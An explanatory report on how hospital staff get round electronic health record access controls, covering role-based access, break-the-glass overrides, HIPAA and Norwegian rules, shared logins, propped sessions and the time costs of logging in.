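# Clinician Workarounds to Electronic Health Record Access Controls and the Overuse of Break-the-Glass Access

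## How hospitals control access to records and why urgent work strains the controls

An electronic health record (EHR) is the computer system in which a hospital keeps its patients' clinical information, including test results, prescriptions and the notes staff write at each visit. Many employees use the system, but most of them have no work reason to open most records, so hospitals restrict who may open which ones. Staff sometimes get around restrictions that are in their way, for example by lending a colleague a password or leaving a computer logged in. Bypassing a control like this to get legitimate work done, with no intent to harm, is usually called a workaround. Many systems also have an official override that opens a record the system would otherwise refuse, often called break-the-glass after the fire alarm behind its pane. The user typically sees a warning and gives a reason, and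 the system logs the access.

Companies that develop AI face a related design problem, though hospitals have faced it for much longer. These companies restrict access to their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. But they may also need to give someone access quickly when something goes wrong.

### One evening shift

A nurse starting an evening shift on a surgical ward types her username into a corridor computer that a dozen colleagues also use. This step is identification, in which she states who she is. She must then prove it, which is authentication. *Health Information System Role-Based Access Control Current Security Trends and Challenges* (de Carvalho Junior and Bandiera-Paiva, 2018) describes the possible proofs as something the user knows, has or is. For the nurse, these could be a password, a smart card or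 a fingerprint.

Once the system has accepted a user's identity, authorisation determines what she may open. Hospitals mostly use role-based access control, which grants access by job and department instead of person by person. The model dates from 1992 and became an American national standard in 2004. An administrator defines a role such as "nurse, surgical ward", attaches permissions to it and assigns the user to it. If she moves to another ward, the administrator changes her role and leaves each role's permissions alone. Roles can also inherit permissions from other roles. In an example from de Carvalho Junior and Bandiera-Paiva, cardiologists and rheumatologists share the permissions of all doctors and a further set for specialists, and each specialty also has some of its own. A person with several roles has the permissions of all of them.

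A nurse's session lasts from login to logout. Each time she opens something, the software checks the permissions tied to her session, but not who is at the keyboard. If she hurries off to answer a call bell without logging out, the next person at that computer works with her permissions and under her name. Hospitals guard against this with a timeout, which closes the session after a set period without activity, though staff have found ways to defeat timeouts.

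The audit log records who opened what, when and, where the system asks for a reason, the reason they gave. It doesn't prevent access, but it lets someone check afterwards, and it is only as reliable as the authentication that identifies the user. Normen's *Access control* (2015), a fact sheet under Norway's code of conduct for information security in health care, says that part of the purpose of authentication is that the log should show the actual person who had access. When a nurse works under a colleague's login, the log shows the colleague's name instead.

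### Why care is hard to write down as rules

The evening goes as the administrator imagined until the medical ward runs out of beds and sends a patient with pneumonia down to surgery. The software still lists him under internal medicine and the nurse's role covers surgical patients, so she can't open his record. The doctor on call is a trainee who changed departments that morning, but the system still has her in the old one. A senior nurse is covering two wards and teaching students on a third, so it isn't always obvious which role she is acting in. At nine a family doctor phones about a woman who went home last week. The surgical nurse remembers her well, but the woman is no longer a patient on the ward.

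All of these people are doing ordinary work. An administrator could write a rule for each case, but new cases would come up the next evening that the rules didn't cover. Somebody also has to maintain every rule, because a correct entry can quickly become outdated, as when a trainee moves between departments. Making the roles broad enough to avoid these problems would let nearly everybody open nearly every record.

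De Carvalho Junior and Bandiera-Paiva reviewed 20 articles on role-based control in health systems, and 17 of them argued for adapting it. The main gaps were emergency access, delegation (one person temporarily passing rights to another) and access across organisations. The reviewers searched for words like "challenges" and "security", so they were likely to find critical articles. Most of the articles propose designs, but few test them. In one controlled experiment that the review describes, Beimel and Peleg compared a role-based model that takes context into account with a model built around whole situations. The two did equally well on simple requests, and the situation model did better on complex decisions that combined several roles and contexts. Peleg's team had devised the situation model, so the result calls for some caution, but it fits the example of the nurse's evening, where the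 simple cases cause no trouble. Hospitals still use role-based control, with added exceptions, and the reviewers found no clear sign that it is obsolete in health care.

When access rules give no clear answer, health record systems tend to allow access and leave the hospital to check afterwards whether it was proper, whereas most secured systems refuse. A bank customer whose transfer is blocked can come back the next day with a passport, but a nurse who is blocked from a record may give penicillin to a patient whose allergy is listed there. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis by the Norwegian researcher Lillian Røstad, draws on audit data, workshops, interviews and observation. It argues that clinicians need to be able to bypass access control because care processes are often unpredictable and fit poorly with strict rules, and that in a crisis the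 availability of information comes before privacy.

Røstad argues for a bypass in "emergency or otherwise unexpected situations", and the second category is much broader. Cardiac arrests are rare on a surgical ward, but unexpected situations come up all evening. A bypass that designers justify by cardiac arrests will also open the record of the pneumonia patient in the wrong bed, and no technical rule clearly separates the two cases. Allowing access when in doubt also makes the people who read the log responsible for control, so it protects patients only to the extent that someone reads it.

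### What US law requires

In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs hospitals' controls on access to electronic health records. The rule dates from 2003 and last changed in 2013. Three provisions in its *Technical safeguards* section (eCFR, the official online code of regulations) affect the use of corridor computers. A hospital must assign each user a unique name or number "for identifying and tracking user identity". It must have procedures for obtaining necessary health information during an emergency. It should also have electronic procedures that end a session after a predetermined time of inactivity. The same section requires hospitals to record and examine activity in their systems and to verify that people are who they claim to be.

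Unique identification and the emergency procedure are "required", while automatic logoff is "addressable". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which administers the rule, explains "addressable" in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), using encryption as its example. The hospital must assess whether an addressable safeguard is reasonable and appropriate in its setting. If it is, the hospital must implement it. If not, the hospital must document why and put an equivalent measure in place where that is reasonable.

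Each provision is sensible on its own, but they conflict with one another. A single emergency account with its password taped inside a cupboard door would give very fast access in a crisis, but it would be impossible to tell who had used it. Personal logins make the log reliable but take time at every change of user, and a short timeout makes staff log in more often. The section leaves hospitals to balance these demands. It does not set a timeout length, define an emergency or prescribe an override, so a break-the-glass button is one of several ways to meet the emergency provision.

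HHS proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025. It would remove the distinction between required and addressable specifications, with limited exceptions. Automatic logoff would therefore become compulsory, though hospitals could still choose any "reasonable and appropriate" interval. The emergency procedure would have to be technical as well as written. Users would have to authenticate with more than one kind of proof, again with limited exceptions, and anyone with administrative or other increased privileges would need a separate identity for using them. Staff would probably notice the second proof most, because it adds a step to logging in, where nurses already lose time.

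As of December 2026, none of this is in force. HHS had planned the final rule for May 2026, but that summer it moved the date to July 2027 and changed the status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The firm suspects that HHS will finalise only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. HHS has given no public reason for the delay, and the new date is a planning estimate, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026).

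HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on its proposed overhaul of the HIPAA security rule, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. An association of health information executives and more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal, objecting to its cost and timelines. In early November the EHR Association, a trade group of record-system vendors, still thought either a final rule or a new proposal might follow. In its post *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the association criticises the draft for tying passwords to "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source. At about the same time, HHS completed a different HIPAA rule, on privacy and the coordination of care, which the GAO, the congressional audit office, reviewed on 3 December.

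Even if the final rule is issued in July 2027 as planned, under the proposal it would take effect 60 days later and hospitals would have another 180 days to comply, until about March 2028. Until then, the 2013 text applies, including the latitude it gives hospitals over logoff.

### What Norway requires

Norway's health authorities base access to records more on the patient's treatment than on the staff member's job title. *EPJ Standard del 2* (2015), a technical standard from the country's directorate of health, Helsedirektoratet, describes how staff decisions about a patient's care can also be the basis for giving access to the record to those who will carry out that care. Helsedirektoratet's later edition, *EPJ standard* (2019), begins with the principle that staff get access only as far as they need it to provide care.

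According to the Normen fact sheet, a role such as "nurse in ward A7" determines which care decisions a person may take or help to carry out, but does not by itself open any record. The record opens once a decision involves that person with that patient. The decision can be as ordinary as an admission, in which case the system can grant access automatically. Access ends when the need for it ends. The national health network Norsk Helsenett notes that section 14 of the Patient Records Regulation requires systems to record automatically when they make information available.

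This scheme helps with the pneumonia patient, because the nurse can read his record, whatever her job title, as soon as somebody records the decision to treat him in surgery. It doesn't help with the family doctor's call, because the nurse's access ended with her involvement in that patient's care. The scheme also depends on staff recording decisions as soon as they make them, but when a patient collapses in a corridor, staff start treatment before they record anything.

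Under the Norwegian code, a hospital may let authorised users grant themselves access on grounds of necessity. It must document the justification and follow up each occasion as a "nonconformity", a departure from normal procedure. Staff whom a patient has barred from the record may still open it this way if the danger to life and health is serious enough. Following up every case is a lot of work, which a hospital can manage while such cases are few, as the code assumes they will be.

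### Workaround, error, snooping and attack

People access records improperly for different reasons, but the log entries may look the same. A nurse whose new smart card has not arrived is using a workaround if she borrows a colleague's to chart a dose she has just given. If she picks the wrong one of two patients named Anna Hansen, notices that the date of birth is wrong and closes the record, she has made an error. If she looks up her former husband's new partner, whom nobody on the ward is treating, she is snooping. If a criminal tricks her into typing her password on a false login page and uses it to copy records, the hospital has suffered an outside attack.

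Snooping differs from a workaround in the reason for opening the record, not the method. A nurse who opens a sick neighbour's record out of worry is snooping, even if she uses her own card and has every permission, because she has no work reason to look. A workaround can break a written rule while only helping the patient. Some cases are less clear, such as a surgeon who reads a former patient's notes to learn whether a repair held. This is arguably work, and hospitals have to decide whether to treat it that way.

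Snooping and card sharing also call for different responses. Discipline makes sense for the nurse who looked up her former husband's partner, but for the borrowed card it mostly treats a symptom, because the next nurse without a card will have the same dose to chart. Regulators' language barely covers card sharing. The opening of HHS's proposal names hacking, ransomware, malfunctions and inadvertent errors as the dangers to health information. Lending a colleague a card fits none of these categories, because hospital staff do it deliberately and for the patient's sake. The proposal addresses something similar much later, when it lists "limitations on sharing passwords" among the topics for yearly staff training.

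## Shared logins

A login is shared when one person works under another person's username, password, card or code. Examples include a nurse borrowing a colleague's smart card to chart a dose, a medical student typing in a doctor's password, and six people working a whole shift on the card that one of them left in the reader. People usually share logins as a workaround, but a borrowed login works just as well for snooping or fraud.

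### Why staff borrow logins

Some staff start work before their access has been set up. *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, 2017) describes this in Israel, where medical students may change departments every week but registration for a login is strict and slow. Temporary staff in England have the same problem. In *Workforce and patient safety* (2024), HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, analysed 30 reports of serious incidents involving them. In one, an 86-year-old woman had blood in her chest after a fall, and access restrictions prevented the locum (a stand-in doctor) from requesting a CT scan, which contributed to a delay. She died two days after admission without having had the scan. HSSIB doesn't discuss shared logins here, but a colleague might understandably offer one in this situation.

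Other clinicians have an account with too few permissions. In *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) note that American residents, doctors in specialist training, change services every 30 days, so their permissions can fall out of date every month. They also report that nurses at some hospitals log in sometimes as nurses and sometimes as doctors.

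A busy senior clinician may also initiate the sharing by delegating a task along with the login it requires. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021), a physician in a Dutch hospital describes how this might happen. A doctor who is busy elsewhere gets a call asking whether a patient may have a certain drug, and answers, "Just fix it, I'm busy". Hassidim and colleagues suspect that such delegation is common on understaffed on-call shifts, when administrative work falls to interns and students whose accounts don't allow it.

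The remaining cause is convenience, when staff have a suitable account of their own but a colleague's is quicker to use. In *Challenges of Confidentiality in Clinical Settings* (Noroozi, Zahedi and colleagues, 2018), one of eight Iranian specialists interviewed said that staff mostly use each other's passwords because they forget their own. The survey *Demographic Comparison of Information Security Behavior Toward Health Information System Protection* (2023) found that health workers shared passwords more often than patients did, and also linked this to workload and forgotten passwords. Rules meant to strengthen passwords can add to the problem. A medical informatics officer told Koppel and colleagues that routine expiry "forces everyone to write down their password", and a doctor who visits a hospital once a month may find the password expired each time and spend as long with the help desk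 as with patients.

The remedy depends on why people share logins. An account on the first day would help the student, and permissions that follow staff from post to post would help the resident. The doctor on the phone needs an official way to hand over a task. None of these would help much when someone finds logging in too slow.

### How common sharing is: the Israeli survey

Hassidim and colleagues surveyed health workers about password sharing with a four-question online form in Hebrew. They emailed it to health workers they worked with, posted it in Facebook groups for medical and paramedical staff, and collected answers from January 2014 to January 2015. They asked whether anyone had ever shared a password with the respondent, because asking whether respondents had given one away might have made them feel guilty and put them off answering.

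Of the 299 respondents, 220 (73.6%) had received at least one colleague's credentials, including all 45 residents but only 38 of the 66 nurses. The question covered their whole careers, so some residents may have been reporting passwords they borrowed as students.

Respondents were also asked why they shared logins. Students and interns (new doctors in their first stage of hospital work) mostly cited missing accounts or permissions, while nurses rarely did. The percentages below compare each group with the other respondents.

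| Group | "No account": this group | "No account": others | "Too few permissions": this group | "Too few permissions": others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 77% | 28% | 56% | 25% |
| Interns | 83% | 33% | 69% | 24% |
| Nurses | 10% | 61% | 15% | 45% |

Nurses borrow logins less than interns do, although their clinical privileges are also limited. Hassidim and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, regulations list what nurses may do, so a hospital can match their permissions to their duties fairly exactly, whereas a doctor's licence covers any medical activity. Second, a nurse who meets a task outside that list can pass it to a doctor, while an intern on call at night may have nobody to pass it to. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them.

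The comparisons in the table are rougher than they look. The reported statistics imply that each covers between 274 and 280 people, although only 220 had received a login, so some respondents were probably giving an opinion about why sharing happens. Many had also selected several job titles, and the form didn't record which job they held when they received a login. The researchers therefore repeated part of the analysis on the 152 people who had selected only one title. Of these, 110 (72%) had received a login. Students, interns and residents had again received significantly more logins than average, and nurses significantly fewer.

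The larger problem is that the people who responded may not be representative. The researchers estimate that about 2,500 people saw the survey, and only 12% responded. The rate among all 2,500 would be 8.8% if none of the non-respondents had ever received a colleague's login, and 96.8% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but milder assumptions also change the figure a lot. If non-respondents had received logins at half the respondents' rate, the overall rate would be about 41%. The bias could go either way, because people who had used a colleague's password may have been more interested in the topic, or they may have avoided a form asking about something that can count as an offence.

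The abstract and results section also disagree about what the survey counted. The abstract reports an average of 4.75 "episodes" per person, but the results section reports 4.75 as the average number of credentials each person received. An intern who used one resident's password every night for a year would have received one credential but had hundreds of episodes. If the results section is right, as its total of 814 credentials suggests, the survey did not measure how often people used the logins. The average also leaves out 49 recipients who gave no number.

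Later writers have tended to drop these qualifications. *Evolution of Medical Students' Perception of the Patient's Right to Privacy* (2022), a Spanish study, cites the survey as showing that more than 70% of medical staff have obtained a colleague's password. The safer reading is that password sharing was familiar to many Israeli clinicians, particularly trainees, and that the rate among all of them is unknown.

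### What researchers saw and what staff admitted

Koppel and colleagues instead interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, as well as 19 managers and specialists in computing and security. They also shadowed clinicians at work and collected reports from medical discussion lists. This method yields no percentages and probably favours striking examples, but it shows how sharing works on a ward, which a four-question form can't do.

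Much of the sharing that Koppel and colleagues found involved passwords and codes posted for others to use, with no personal agreement between a lender and a borrower. Staff had stuck notes with passwords on medical devices and in medication preparation rooms. Whole units shared one password for a device and taped it on. In emergency departments, staff wrote the code to a locked supply room on its door so that colleagues who forgot it could still get supplies. One vendor handed out stickers for users to write their username and password on and post on the monitor. Koppel and colleagues conclude that workarounds are the norm and that staff often teach them as correct practice.

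Hospital staff outside the United States also leave passwords on display. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* (Carboni, Brightwell and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of two small Swedish county hospitals, where staff stuck passwords above their computers and someone had written one on a consultation room wall. The same staff protected the medical records carefully but were less careful with information such as the day's patient list. Carboni and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians make informed judgements about risk, and that the usual remedy, more security training, does not address the cause. They may be right about the patient lists, but a password on a wall is harder to defend as an informed judgement because its owner cannot control who reads it.

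Boonstra and colleagues got different answers about login sharing from physicians and support staff. They interviewed 17 people in the internal medicine and support departments of one Dutch hospital and observed six users at work. They never saw anyone share a login, and most interviewees denied doing it. None of the physicians admitted it, but five members of the support team confirmed that it happened, and one called it regrettable. Sharing clearly violated hospital policy, so physicians had a reason to deny it, while support staff could speak of it as something others did. Interviews with clinicians alone might have suggested that the hospital had no problem. Official checks, including a Norwegian audit, have also found lent logins.

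In Spain, a 2017 national protocol bars medical students from electronic records, although they are supposed to learn clinical work from real patients. In *The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality*, Beltran-Aroca, Ruiz-Montero and colleagues (2021) surveyed final-year students at Spain's universities between November 2019 and March 2020. Of 245 students, 145 (59.2%) had opened patients' records with a login supplied by a health professional. Only about one in six of those 145 had the patient's consent.

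This survey also had a low response rate, with 474 students completing the questionnaire, or 6.7% of those who entered medical school in 2014. The researchers drew the 245 from them in proportion to the size of each university, which balances the universities but can't correct for who chose to reply. They think their figures are more likely too low than too high, because students may have given socially acceptable answers. They also note that Britain allows students on the treating team to see the record, and that by 2016 nearly all American centres did too. A Spanish doctor who wants a student to read a chart has to lend the student a login or open the chart for them.

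### What the audit log loses

Suppose a student, Lea, opens a patient's record with Dr Berg's password. The audit log names Dr Berg, so if the hospital later searches it for the records Lea has read, it will not find this one. If the patient complains that someone looked without good reason, Dr Berg has to explain an access she knows nothing about, and she may not remember lending the password. A Dutch physician told Boonstra and colleagues that, once you have shared your details, "you never know if these details will be used again without your knowledge".

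Sharing also weakens the log as evidence against people who never share. If everyone on a ward knows that staff share logins, a nurse who looked up her neighbour's record can say that someone else must have used her login. The hospital would need other evidence, such as a duty roster or camera footage, to show who was at the keyboard.

Shared logins also hide accesses that should have stood out. If Lea had used her own account, the system might have refused her or made her use an override and state a reason, and either would have left a record for reviewers. Under Dr Berg's name the access looks ordinary, because Dr Berg treats the patient. A hospital can therefore record few refusals and overrides because its staff borrow logins. Reviewers can catch some cases, such as when a username is active on two wards at once or belongs to someone on holiday, but a password used on the same corridor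 computer while its owner is on shift leaves no such clue.

The same confusion gets into the medical record, because the system records the borrower's entries under the lender's name. One of the Dutch support staff feared that someone without the necessary knowledge might order a drug to which the patient was allergic. Koppel and colleagues mention a hospital technician who used a physician's PIN code to create false patient reports. The Associated Press (2014) reported that a radiology technician in Georgia used doctors' logins to enter more than 1,000 negative mammogram results over about 18 months. Prosecutors said that ten of the mammograms were actually positive. According to the authorities, she wanted to avoid the paperwork involved in a radiologist's review. This was fraud rather than a workaround, but it depended on the same weakness, because the system accepted a doctor's login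 as proof that a doctor had read the image.

### Shared smartcards in an English emergency department

In December 2006, South Warwickshire General Hospitals NHS Trust, a public hospital organisation in England, installed a new patient administration system. Each user needed a personal smartcard and a passcode, and logging in took 60 to 90 seconds. The trust's board decided this was too slow for its emergency department and let clinicians there share cards, according to Digital Health's *South Warwickshire authorises shared smartcard use* (2007).

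A doctor who logged in 20 times a shift would spend 20 to 30 minutes waiting. The trust argued that the arrangement covered only two computers in a secure area that only clinical staff could reach, and that national policy allowed for team working. Its acting IT director reported that the approach had worked, based in part on the help desk having no record of incidents. This is weak evidence, since a shared card makes improper access much harder to notice. A spokesperson for the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, objected that sharing "disrupts the audit trail".

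Connecting for Health, the agency in charge of NHS computing, had warned in July 2006 that sharing smart cards was misconduct. Hogge (2007) recounts in *South Warwickshire clinicians sharing smart cards* that after the news broke, the agency said individual trusts were responsible for security and that there was "no question" of confidentiality having been compromised. It's hard to see how the agency could be sure of this when the log could no longer show who had used the card.

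The government was more careful in a parliamentary answer of 5 March, printed in Hansard's *Medical Records* (2007). It said it had no evidence of sharing beyond teams that legitimately needed the records, but conceded that the practice could "undermine the assurance" of confidentiality. It added that team members had routinely shared information before smartcards existed.

The trust had reversed its decision by the time the House of Commons Health Committee published *The Electronic Patient Record* in September 2007. The committee heard from the Assistant Information Commissioner, a privacy regulator, who wanted card sharing "stamped out", and from a doctor who thought that cards would remain an obstacle unless access was instantaneous. The supplier's representative largely agreed with the doctors, saying that staff had shared cards because logging in took too long and that it ought to take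 ten seconds. At that speed, the 20 logins would take a little over three minutes.

In a poll of more than 300 family doctors the following year, one in six knew of health service staff in their area who shared smartcards, and one in 20 admitted sharing their own, according to Digital Health's *CfH condemns smartcard sharing* (2008). As in the Dutch hospital, people reported more sharing by others than by themselves, although several doctors may have had the same colleague in mind. The doctors blamed slow logins, work at several terminals, and cards lost or left at home. Connecting for Health replied that the card took only seconds and that the software behind it probably caused any delays. Patient.info's *How to prevent smartcard sharing and why it matters*, an undated guide for British general practices, still describes sharing as a current problem.

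### Would stronger authentication end sharing?

Passwords are easy to share, and the proposed American rule on a second proof of identity would encourage the use of something harder to hand over, such as a card or a fingerprint. Hassidim and colleagues doubt that this would work and think it could make matters worse. Staff can leave a card out for others to use, they argue, and biometric checks may drive staff to avoid the electronic system and write on paper, where information can go missing. They would rather make systems easier to use and let junior staff take full privileges for a single action, with notice to a senior colleague.

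South Warwickshire's experience supports their point about cards. Its staff had both a card and a passcode, two kinds of proof, and still shared access with the board's approval. The prediction about paper is more speculative, and the Israeli survey didn't test it. Biometrics also have practical difficulties in hospitals. Connecting for Health rejected fingerprint readers because so many staff wear gloves, and it judged face and retina recognition immature, though that was in 2007 and the technology has improved greatly since. Koppel and colleagues describe a large city hospital where a death certificate required a doctor's digital thumbprint. The reader recognised only one doctor's thumbs, so that doctor signed every certificate, even for patients treated by someone else.

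The objection is partly right. Staff can't give a fingerprint over the phone or tape one to a monitor, so a quick, reliable reader should reduce both delegation at a distance and borrowing for convenience. The BMA's chairman, James Johnson, suggested something similar in 2007, individual devices that staff would press onto a reader. He called sharing "totally unacceptable" and repeated logging in "complete nonsense", according to Digital Health's *BMA chair says smart card policy 'preposterous'* (2007). But a faster reader doesn't help a student with no account or an intern whose account lacks a permission. If the hospital introduces the reader before fixing their access, a colleague can still log in for them and step aside.

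It is too early to say how staff behave once passwords are gone, because few hospitals have got that far. Imprivata, a company that sells login systems, surveyed more than 200 American healthcare IT and security leaders in 2025. Sixty per cent said their organisations still relied heavily on passwords, and 7% had fully replaced them for all staff, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Healthcare IT Leaders Embrace Passwordless Authentication in Principle, but Deployment Remains Elusive*. These figures cover the technology hospitals have bought, not how many people use each password.

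## Sessions left open or kept alive

Staff can use a colleague's access without a password if the colleague's session is still open. Some sessions stay open by accident because people in a hurry forget to log out. Others are propped, meaning staff deliberately keep them alive or leave them for others to use. Koppel and colleagues collected examples of both through interviews and observations.

### Why ending a session is harder than starting one

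A user logs in by typing a password or holding a card to a reader, for example, but may leave without logging out when called away to a patient. The computer can then detect her absence only from indirect signs, such as an idle keyboard. Some medical security officers call this the de-authentication problem.

Mouse and keyboard activity doesn't reliably show whether a user is still at the computer. A doctor who reads a long note without touching the mouse looks absent, while two nurses who use the same computer one after the other look like one person who never left. A strict logout rule will interrupt the doctor, and a lenient one will leave the first nurse's session open for the second, so designers can choose which error happens more often but can't avoid both.

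Logging out properly isn't always easy either. At one hospital, IT staff added a key combination that forced a logout on only some machines, so clinicians who used it everywhere left some sessions open. Koppel and colleagues also describe a record system that would not let clinicians end a session until they had ordered blood thinners for any patient who met the criteria, including patients already on them. Clinicians ordered a second dose, which could have killed a patient who received it, then logged out, logged in again and cancelled the order.

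### How each method fails on a ward

The most common way to end unattended sessions is an inactivity timeout. It is simple, but any keystroke from anyone restarts the clock. At one hospital, medical teams expected their most junior member to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard so that no session would expire. This left the computers no better protected than a longer timeout would have.

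Timeouts also fail when staff are too busy with a patient to touch the keyboard. Thompson, Khalid and colleagues interviewed 12 American clinicians for *Your imaging may be stone-cold normal, but if they look sick*. One, a nurse, said she needed one computer to stay up during an emergency, but it logged everyone out if nobody touched it for a few minutes, which she thought could be dangerous. She suggested a button to keep the system open.

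A proximity sensor detects whether someone is in front of the computer, so it should keep the session open while a doctor is reading. Clinicians at one hospital put Styrofoam cups over the detectors, so sessions stayed open after people walked away. Sensors can also be too sensitive where many people work close together, as on most wards.

With a badge tap, the user holds an identity card to a reader to open a session and again to lock it. The second tap means the computer doesn't have to detect that the user has left, but the user has to remember it. Houston Methodist's *Use Badge Tap/Single Sign-On Correctly*, a page of instructions for hospital staff, tells them to always tap out. If someone forgets, the session stays open and the hospital has to rely on a timer to lock it.

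Some systems allow each user only one session at a time. This limits how many sessions a person can leave open, but it doesn't detect when someone has walked away. A nurse told Koppel and colleagues about a hospital whose system refused a login if the user was already logged in elsewhere, without usefully identifying where. Nurses there were often called away from their mobile computers. One who had cleaned and gowned for surgery might then find that she was still logged in somewhere. She had to either take off the gown or shout for a colleague outside the sterile area to stop work and log her out. Until then, anybody who walked past her old session could use it.

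### Why staff leave sessions open on purpose

Many of the examples involve clinicians keeping their place at a computer. Koppel and colleagues report observations by the researcher Rosa Heckle, who saw nurses drape sweaters over mobile computers, put large signs with their names on them, hide them or lower the laptop screens, all to avoid logging out. She also saw clinicians offer a logged-in session to the next person as a "professional courtesy", even during security training. In *Security Dilemma*, Heckle (2011) argues that clinicians decide unconsciously every day whether to comply with a security measure or accept some insecurity to get their work done. This explains the courtesy better than carelessness does, because logging out would have made the next person wait and looked a little rude.

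Nurses at one hospital left sessions open because their new electronic system didn't accept future times. They took patients from a preparation area to an operating room two minutes away, and the operating room needed the arrival time to the minute. On paper, they had written the current time plus two minutes before setting off. With the new system, they had to come back to the computer with the patient's record, in the preparation area, to enter the time. So they stayed logged in and switched off the monitor while they moved the patient. Anyone who turned the monitor on would have found the session open. Faster logins would have helped a little, but letting nurses enter a time a few minutes ahead would have removed the reason for the workaround.

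### What a short timeout costs

A physician complained to Koppel and colleagues about a clinic's dictation system that timed out after five minutes. Logging in again took a minute, and he estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in. That implies about 90 logins a day, or roughly one every nine minutes.

The estimate is possible. Each cycle would include a minute of logging in and five idle minutes before the session closed, leaving a little over three minutes for dictation and everything else. But it is one person's recollection, and nobody timed him. *How Physicians Can Save 56 Hours Per Year* (Bain, 2019) reports that primary care clinicians at a medical group in Wisconsin logged in 81 times a day on average, which makes the number of logins more believable. But each login there took only 7 to 12 seconds. At 10 seconds each, the physician's 90 logins would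 have taken 15 minutes.

The length of the timeout also matters, because a clinician has to log in again only after a pause longer than the timeout. Suppose the timeout is T minutes, a login takes L minutes and the working day has D minutes. Each timeout login follows at least T idle minutes, so there can be at most D / (T + L) of them, and they can take at most D × L / (T + L) minutes in total. The table gives this maximum for a 14-hour day.

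| Timeout | 60-second login | 30-second login | 10-second login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 280 min | 168 min | 65 min |
| 5 minutes | 140 min | 76 min | 27 min |
| 10 minutes | 76 min | 40 min | 14 min |
| 20 minutes | 40 min | 20 min | 7 min |

Real losses would be much smaller, because the maximum assumes that the user returns the moment each session closes, logs in and immediately goes idle again. Still, the maximum shows that the physician could not have lost 90 minutes with a ten-minute timeout.

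The maximum depends only on the ratio of timeout to login time, so halving the login time has the same effect on it as doubling the timeout, without the security risk of leaving abandoned screens open for longer. A hospital that wants short timeouts without propped sessions therefore has good reason to speed up logins first. Staff who move from one computer to another also have to log in at each of them, however long the timeout is.

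### Wrong patient, wrong name

An open session can lead a clinician to treat the wrong patient. Suppose Dr Holm leaves the record of the patient in bed 4 on the screen. Dr Lind comes to the computer, thinks the open order form belongs to her own patient in bed 9, and prescribes a drug. The order is placed for the patient in bed 4. Koppel cites his own earlier work, which documented physicians ordering medication for the wrong patient in this way. The person using the computer may not be breaking any rules, and may not notice that someone else is logged in.

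The same order would carry Dr Holm's name. As with a borrowed password, the log then names the wrong person, but here the account's owner hasn't agreed to share it and the person using it may not know it is someone else's. For *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 nurses at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, in early 2024 about records that don't match what happened. One nurse said that some colleagues don't log out of their handheld device when their shift ends. If she doesn't check carefully, she may use it all day on the previous shift's account, and "all the charges and records for the day end up under their name".

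Another nurse in the study described a more deliberate workaround. The hospital lets only nurse leaders correct a record after 24 hours. "We all know our leader's code", she said, and nurses use it to make corrections, often without telling the leader. Sharing this login has a worse effect than the forgotten handheld, because the rule exists so that a senior person looks at late changes, and the system will show that one did even when the leader didn't know about them.

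The study can't show how common either practice is. All 12 nurses came from one hospital, several were recruited for their experience with its computer systems, and Wang and colleagues relied on what the nurses told them without observing their work or checking the records. They also warn that nurses may have played down bad habits. The handheld example is still useful because the nurse wasn't objecting to the security rules. She had her own account and no reason to avoid it, and she just didn't notice that the session was someone else's.

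### What badge taps have achieved

Hospitals have mostly tried to make logging in faster. Single sign-on lets a user open many clinical programs with one login. When it is combined with a badge reader, the user usually types a password at the start of the shift and then only taps a card for some hours afterwards.

Gellert, Crouch and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical impact and value of workstation single sign-on*, measured the effect of single sign-on in six American hospitals run by their employer, CHRISTUS Health. They timed two rounds of 20 logins at each hospital and combined the averages with a week's count of 65,202 logins by 2,256 active users. A typed login took 29.3 seconds on average. With single sign-on, the first login of a shift took 34.6 seconds, but later ones took 16.4. The calculated saving for the week was 168.3 hours across the six hospitals.

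That is about four and a half minutes per user per week. The figure is an estimate, because the researchers had no count of logins from before the change and assumed the number had been the same. If staff had been leaving sessions open to avoid the 29-second login, they would have logged in less often before the change, and the saving would be smaller. The study also left out mobile computers, the machines on which Heckle saw the sweaters, because their set-up varied too much. They made up about 18% of the workstations with the new system.

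Bain's letter claims a far larger saving, 17 minutes per clinician per day. The Wisconsin clinicians had more to gain because they had to sign in every time they opened a patient's chart, and they mistyped about 24 times a day. The letter puts the old total at 125 sign-ins, but 81 logins and 24 failed attempts add up to 105, which is the number that fits the 17 minutes. The letter also doesn't subtract the time the taps take, one to two seconds each.

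The largest study, *Clinician Time Savings and Financial Value of Workstation Single Sign-On* (Gellert, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), reported even larger savings across 55 hospitals in Britain and Ireland. A nurse and an engineer timed logins with a stopwatch before and after the hospitals introduced single sign-on. Desktop logins became 60.5% shorter on average, with large differences between hospitals. The abstract reports a mean saving of 316 hours per clinician per year, but dividing the study's total of 3.34 million hours by its 43,856 clinicians gives about 76.

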